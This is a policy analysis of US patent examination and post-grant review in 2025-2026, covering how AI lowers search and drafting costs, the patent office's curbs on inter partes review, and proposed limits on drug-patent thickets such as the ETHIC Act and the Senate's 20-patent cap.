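Almost every applicant will soon use AI for something, so disclosing it would give an examiner very little information and wouldn't show whether the invention is new. Disclosure might help in the narrower case where software came up with the invention and no human can truthfully claim to be the inventor, but an applicant in that position has a reason to keep quiet.

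American patent applicants must disclose the prior art they know about, but they don't have to search for it. Lemley considered requiring a search and estimated that it would add $8,000 to $10,000 to the cost of most applications, including the extra argument it would cause. He concluded that it wasn't worth it. AI changes that calculation more than any other in this section. If a search took $200 in software and an hour of a lawyer's time at $525, searching for all 475,000 applications would cost about $345 million a year, plus the cost of the extra argument. At Lemley's prices, which include that argument, the total would be roughly $4 billion.

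Companies have avoided searching for prior art partly because they fear claims of willful infringement. Congress could say that a required search doesn't count as evidence of willfulness. A bigger problem is that applicants would be searching for documents they hope not to find. They could choose a weak search tool or hide the one important document among 300 others, though the patent office now charges more for lists of over 50.

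The office could avoid this problem by running the search itself and making a program like ASAP! compulsory. Each applicant would receive the ten closest documents and have to explain how its claims differ from them before examination starts. A language model could draft that explanation in minutes, so the filer's cost would stay low. But courts could hold the patent owner to the explanation years later, much as one did in the AndroGel suit against Perrigo.

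## Can weak patents be challenged or limited after they are granted?

Examiners will let some weak patents through, however much time and software they get. A company that faces one can challenge it in court or ask the patent office to look at it again. The office has two main procedures for this.

The stronger option is inter partes review (IPR). Anyone except the owner can file a petition, even without a stake in the dispute, though a company facing a suit over the patent has only a year to file. The petition has to rely on earlier patents and printed publications. Since September 2025, it must also show where each element of the challenged claim appears in them, according to Fish & Richardson's *2025 Post-Grant Annual Report*. The patent office accepts the petition only if the challenger has a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim. Both sides then present evidence, and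 three judges of the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board normally rule within a year. A canceled claim can no longer be enforced against anyone, but if the judges uphold the claim, the challenger can't repeat the same arguments in court.

Ex parte reexamination is a simpler procedure in which anyone can send the patent office earlier documents that raise a "substantial new question" about a patent. The office has three months to decide whether they do. If so, specialist examiners review the claims again with the owner and cancel, narrow or confirm them. The requester normally can't answer the owner's arguments, but can still make its own in court.

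| | Defense in court | IPR | Ex parte reexamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | A company facing a suit or threat | Anyone but the owner | Anyone |
| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | More likely than not | More likely than not |
| Who decides | Judge or jury | Three patent judges | Examiners |
| Challenger's part | Full | Full | Little after the request |
| Challenger's cost | About $1.35 million for the whole defense | About $350,000 through the hearing, plus fees | Mainly the cost of one request |

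### How review became harder to get

In fiscal 2024, the patent office accepted 68 percent of petitions. In February 2025, it withdrew a memo that had limited its power to reject petitions for reasons other than their merits, and a month later the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, took over those decisions. She rejected one petition partly because the patent had been in force for almost eight years, which had given its owner "settled expectations". She also rejected five petitions from iRhythm, which makes heart monitors, after finding that it had known about one of the patents since 2013. A challenger could sometimes still get an old patent reviewed by showing that the examiner had overlooked an important document.

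John Squires became director that September and soon also took over decisions on the merits. During his first year, the office accepted about 40 percent of petitions, the lowest rate ever, according to Unified Patents, which itself files challenges. Several companies asked the Federal Circuit to intervene, but it turned them all down.

Challengers responded by filing fewer IPR petitions, with a record low of 57 in the second quarter of 2026 and 98 in the third. Reexamination requests reached a record 331 in the second quarter, then fell to 198 in the third. Based on Unified Patents' percentages, there were about 750 fewer IPR petitions in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025 and about 370 more reexamination requests, so reexamination replaced roughly half of the lost challenges.

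The reexamination unit is also short of examiners. At the end of September it had 52 active examiners, down from about 70 in 2023 and 2024, and 1,354 open cases, more than twice as many as in January 2025. It closed 166 cases in the third quarter. At that pace, the existing cases alone would take about two years to clear.

Since April, patent owners have been able to file a paper of up to 30 pages, free of charge, arguing that the patent office should refuse a request to reexamine their patent. The office has refused more requests since then, but the papers themselves seem to make little difference. It refused 14.8 percent of requests where the owner filed a paper and 14.0 percent where the owner didn't.

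The office has recently loosened its control of IPR. Squires and Duffy (2026), in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, told the board's judges that from November 16 they would again decide whether a petition is strong enough. Squires still screens every petition first and can reject it on other grounds. The share of petitions rejected this way fell from about 60 percent in June 2025 to 15 percent in September 2026. The memo says challengers have adapted to the policy. They presumably did so partly by not filing petitions they expected to lose, so the lower rejection rate doesn't mean that review is as easy to get as it was in 2024.

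A rule that the office proposed in October 2025 could make the restrictions harder to reverse. Fish & Richardson's *USPTO's Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review* (2026) describes three bars, which the director could lift only in extraordinary circumstances:

- The office would refuse a petition if a court or the office itself had already upheld the claim against prior art, even in a case brought by somebody else.
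- It would refuse if another case was likely to decide the patent's validity first.
- The challenger would have to give up its prior-art arguments everywhere else.

The office sent a final version to the White House for review on July 22, 2026. Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* reports dozens of meetings there with supporters and opponents. *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes* (McDermott, 2026) reports that it was still under review in mid-October, when a group of patent owners urged the administration to finish it. The office doesn't appear to have published it by early December.

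### Harassment, or the cheapest answer to a weak patent?

Patent owners say that review lets big companies wear small ones down with repeated challenges. *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB*, from the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), supports this with the patent office's own figures. C4IP campaigns for strong patents, and Stewart, who designed the 2025 restrictions, now runs it. More than 80 percent of IPRs run alongside a lawsuit in which the same challenger disputes the patent's validity, and 54 percent of petitions target a patent that also faces at least one other petition. An owner that wins one review can still face another, because the result binds only the losing challenger and its close associates. Defending three petitions through a hearing costs about $1 million, which could ruin a company with one product and one patent.

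The 54 percent figure counts petitions from every challenger, so it includes cases where a patent owner sued a dozen companies and several of them filed petitions. But repeat petitions by the same company are harder to excuse. C4IP cites a 2018 study that found 56 percent of Apple's petitions challenged claims Apple had already challenged.

C4IP's evidence on small inventors is less convincing. It says that small entities had obtained 30 percent of the patents challenged in IPR, compared with 16 percent of similar patents. That figure dates from 2015 and is based on who obtained the patents, not who owned them when they were challenged. C4IP replies, fairly, that the hope of selling its patent helps a small company attract investors. But by the time of the challenge, the owner who has to pay for the defense may be an assertion firm. In the first nine months of 2026, about two-thirds of petitions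 to the board against high-tech patents whose owners were classified targeted non-practicing entities.

Challengers point out that inter partes review (IPR) costs much less than a trial and uses a standard of proof they have a realistic chance of meeting. The proposed rule drew more than 11,000 comments, most from individuals who thought it would make invalid patents too hard to challenge.

The PREVAIL Act, a bill before Congress, would go further than the rule. It would require clear and convincing evidence in IPR, as courts do, and allow petitions only from nonprofits and companies with a stake in the patent. The limit on petitioners would probably shut out firms like Unified Patents, which challenge patents that their members worry about. In April 2026, Fish & Richardson considered the bill's prospects uncertain.

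### What happens if drafting gets cheaper and review gets scarcer?

Suppose a challenger spends $150,000 on each petition and another $200,000 if the patent office accepts it, figures close to C4IP's. If the office accepts 68 percent of petitions, each completed review costs $421,000 on average, including the money spent on rejected petitions. If it accepts 40 percent, each costs $575,000. That increase of more than a third could easily outweigh what AI saves on searching for prior art.

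Even in 2024, inter partes review (IPR) was a poor defense against a single suit that could be settled cheaply, because a defendant wouldn't spend $350,000 to avoid a $50,000 settlement. IPR works better when defendants sued over the same patent share the cost. Non-practicing entities have typically filed about 13 suits on each patent they assert, and 13 defendants splitting $350,000 would pay about $27,000 each. If AI screening lets an owner sue 13 companies over 13 different patents, each defendant needs its own petition and must pay the full cost.

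The proposed rule would also give owners a reason to sue a poorly funded defendant first. If that defendant failed to prove the patent invalid at trial, later defendants couldn't get an IPR on the same claims, even with much better prior art. Few suits reach a ruling, so this might not happen often. Owners could more easily use the rule's bar on reviews that would finish after a trial by suing in courts that reach trial quickly, which Fish & Richardson expects them to do.

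Using AI to monitor patents could make it harder for companies to challenge them later. The iRhythm decision counted early knowledge of a patent against the challenger. A company that receives automatic warnings about thousands of patents can't afford to challenge them all, and if it challenges one years later, the early warning may count against it.

Cheap drafting also gives patent owners more reason to object to these challenges. A petition or reexamination request costs money to answer, and AI can search for prior art and draft one against almost any patent. Supporters of the PREVAIL Act say some people already file challenges to push down a company's share price or extort a settlement. Reexamination is the easier of the two to abuse because the requester can stay anonymous. Unified Patents couldn't identify the requester in 18 percent of third-quarter requests, up from 6 percent in the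 first half of the year.

A higher fee, refunded to challengers who win, would discourage weak petitions without blocking strong ones. Rejecting petitions because a patent is old or a trial is near has little to do with whether the patent is valid.

The director can also order a reexamination without waiting for a challenger. In November 2025, Squires ordered one for a Nintendo patent on game mechanics, the first such order since 2012. The office could use its AI search tools to look for other granted patents worth reexamining, but it would need more examiners to do the reexaminations.

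### Limits on linked patents

Review deals with one patent at a time, so clearing a thicket this way is slow. Other proposals would limit how many patents an owner can use against a rival. *Clearing Dense Drug-Patent Thickets* (Chao, Whalen and colleagues, 2024) is the best published test of these proposals and applies two of them to Humira and Revlimid. BioSpace's *Lessons From Humira on How to Tackle Unjust Extensions of Drug Monopolies*, written by one of the study's authors, gives the main results. By this count, Humira had 105 patents, with 436 terminal disclaimers among them.

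Under the first proposal, a 2024 patent office rule, defeating one patent would have made the patents tied to it by terminal disclaimers unenforceable. A rival that defeated Humira's main patent and five others would have removed 43 percent of the drug's patent thicket, or about 45 patents. At Goode and Chao's estimate of $774,000 per challenge, six challenges would cost about $4.6 million, compared with about $35 million for 45. The rule could have removed 70 percent of Revlimid's patents.

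The Humira result assumes that the rival can defeat the patent on the active ingredient, which is usually the strongest. The result may also matter less than it seems for a company entering the market after 2016, because any patent tied to that one by a disclaimer should have expired with it.

In a statement republished by Publicnow, Senator Thom Tillis objected that the rule would make it "nearly impossible" for inventors to benefit from continuations, because losing part of one patent could mean losing all the later ones. The rule would have covered every industry, so a start-up with two software patents would have faced the same risk as AbbVie. The office dropped the rule after many such complaints.

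The ETHIC Act would apply only to suits against makers of generics and biosimilars. According to *Eliminating Thickets to Improve Competition (ETHIC) Act*, a summary from Senator Peter Welch's office, a patent owner could assert only one patent of its choice from each group linked by terminal disclaimers. It couldn't use the others in a separate suit against the same rival. The study found that a 2024 version would have limited AbbVie to 24 of its 105 patents and Celgene, Revlimid's maker, to 12 of its 30.

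*Hawley, Welch Introduce Legislation Targeting 'Patent Thickets' to Reduce Prescription Drug Prices* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, puts the bill's savings at $16 billion over ten years but doesn't explain how it got that number. It also says that if a court strikes down one patent in a group, the duplicates are struck down too. Welch's summary describes a narrower bill, which only stops the owner from using those duplicates against the same company. A second biosimilar maker could still face another patent from the group. The patent office's rule would have protected that second company as well, which is one reason the BioSpace article recommends combining the rule with the bill.

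The IP Policy Institute objects that the owner would have to pick its patent before seeing how the rival makes its drug, so the case could depend on "an early guess". Courts already narrow the list of patents in stages as the facts come out. The objection to the timing is reasonable, and Congress could address it by letting the owner switch patents once after discovery.

The institute also doubts a witness's claim to the Senate in November that the bill would have brought Stelara's competitors to market sooner. Under the bill, Stelara's owner could still have asserted four of its six patents against Amgen. Limiting an owner to asserting one patent from each group does little when the owner has a small set of distinct patents.

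Manchester (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, opposes special rules for one industry and wants better patent examination instead. That would help with future patents, but it can't shrink the thickets companies already own.

### The Senate's cap of 20

The Affordable Prescriptions for Patients Act would simply cap the number of patents of certain types that the owner of an original drug could assert in a suit against a biosimilar maker. The cap would be 20, and no more than ten of those could have been issued after the owner gave the biosimilar maker its first list of patents. The bill covers only biologics, so it wouldn't have affected Revlimid.

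The bill text in the Congressional Record (2026) has large exceptions to the cap. The cap counts only patents that the owner filed more than four years after the drug's approval, or that cover a manufacturing method the owner doesn't use itself. Patents on using the drug to treat or diagnose a disease are exempt. A judge can raise the limit for good cause, for example if the biosimilar maker withheld information or changed its product. The cap protects a biosimilar maker only if it completes the patent dance, a formal exchange of information. It would apply only to biosimilar applications submitted after the bill becomes law.

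Chao and colleagues' study didn't test this cap. AbbVie asserted 74 patents against Boehringer and had 18 US patents on additional medical uses. As a rough estimate, AbbVie could still have asserted 38 patents if all 18 were among the 74 and the rest counted toward the cap. It could have asserted more if it had filed some of the others early enough to escape the cap.

| Rule | Humira patents left for a rival to face | Cost of challenging them at $774,000 each |
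|---|---|---|
| No limit | 105 | $81 million |
| 2024 patent office rule, after six successful challenges | About 60 | $46 million, plus $4.6 million for the six |
| One per linked group (ETHIC Act) | 24 | $19 million |
| Cap of 20 with exceptions | Roughly 38 of the 74 asserted against Boehringer | $29 million |

Several critics think the cap is too weak. *The Innovation/Access Tradeoff, Part 1000* predicts only a modest effect, because the cap leaves out many patents and judges usually limit the number in a trial anyway. *Proposed BPCIA Reform Legislation Likely to Have Little Effect Even if Passed* (2024), from the law firm Goodwin, reaches a similar conclusion. Duan, who studied an earlier version of the cap for the R Street Institute, a think tank, likes the general approach but finds the limits too generous to drug companies.

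The Congressional Budget Office was more optimistic about an earlier bill. It expected biosimilars to arrive about two years sooner and prices of the affected drugs to fall by about 20 percent, according to Goodwin's article on Mondaq. But the office looked at the patents that owners said they might assert, and owners can list many more patents than they take to court.

C4IP (2026) has the opposite complaint, that the bill would stop owners from enforcing valid patents because of their number and filing dates. This is true, and it is a drawback if the twenty-first patent protects something useful. The power to raise the limit should help in such cases, though the two sides can then also argue over whether to raise it.

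### Why a cap still works when patents are cheap

A rival could defeat 99 patents and still face an injunction over the hundredth, according to *Anatomy of Biosimilar Patent Legislation* (2025), a white paper from the Association for Accessible Medicines, the generic makers' trade group. If a rival has a 95 percent chance of defeating each patent, as in the earlier example, it has a 29 percent chance of defeating all 24 independent patents. If AI helps the owner build up 48, that chance falls to 9 percent. But if the owner can assert only 24 of them, the chance stays near 29 percent, though it may be somewhat lower because the owner can pick its strongest patents.

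This is the same effect that a page limit had in the contest model. Fees have to rise as drafting costs fall to keep deterring anyone, but a cap's effect doesn't depend on what a patent costs. Under a cap, the rival's chances also don't change if examiners make more mistakes, at least as long as the owner already has more patents than it can use.

Patent owners would look for ways around a cap, and cheap drafting would help them. The simplest way is to put more claims into each patent, since the cap in both bills applies to patents rather than claims, and a rival has to defeat or avoid every claim the owner asserts. At current fees, a patent with 200 claims, 30 of them independent, costs an extra $52,200. Humira earned that much in about a minute and a half. Judges can limit the number of claims in a case, but neither bill requires them to.

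Under the Senate's cap, a company could also file more patents in the first four years after approval. Fifty applications at $19,600 each would cost about $1 million. The company would have to write them before it knew what its rivals' products looked like, and it couldn't easily adjust them later. The bill counts patents by their actual filing date, so a continuation filed in year eight counts toward the cap even if it relies on a description from year two. The exemption for medical uses is probably the larger gap, because a company could file more patents on doses and patient groups at any time.

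Under the ETHIC Act, patent owners would try to avoid terminal disclaimers. The IP Policy Institute expects them to argue longer with examiners, and expects some patents to run for their full term without a disclaimer. Owners who avoided disclaimers would risk losing patents in court, since a court can strike down an obvious variant that has no disclaimer. Arguing with examiners would get cheaper if AI agents learned to write good replies.

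Jones Day's *US Senate Passes Bill Limiting Number of Patents Asserted Against Biosimilar Applicants* (2024), about the previous version of the Senate's bill, predicts that more biosimilar makers will join the patent dance to benefit from the cap. That would give more patent owners the chance to draft claims that match a rival's manufacturing process. The bill's main protection against this is its limit of ten late patents.

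### Where the bills stand

The Senate passed the Affordable Prescriptions for Patients Act without objection on July 21, 2026, and Senator John Cornyn's office urged the House to pass it too in *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Grassley, Durbin Bill to Lower Drug Costs Passes Senate Unanimously* (2026). Bipartisan versions of the ETHIC Act were pending in both chambers in October, according to R Street Institute's *Patent Thickets, Product Hops, and Skinny Labels* (2026).

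Neither had become law by December 4, when C4IP asked congressional leaders to keep both out of any year-end package. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. The Senate also unanimously passed a version of the cap in July 2024, but it expired without becoming law.
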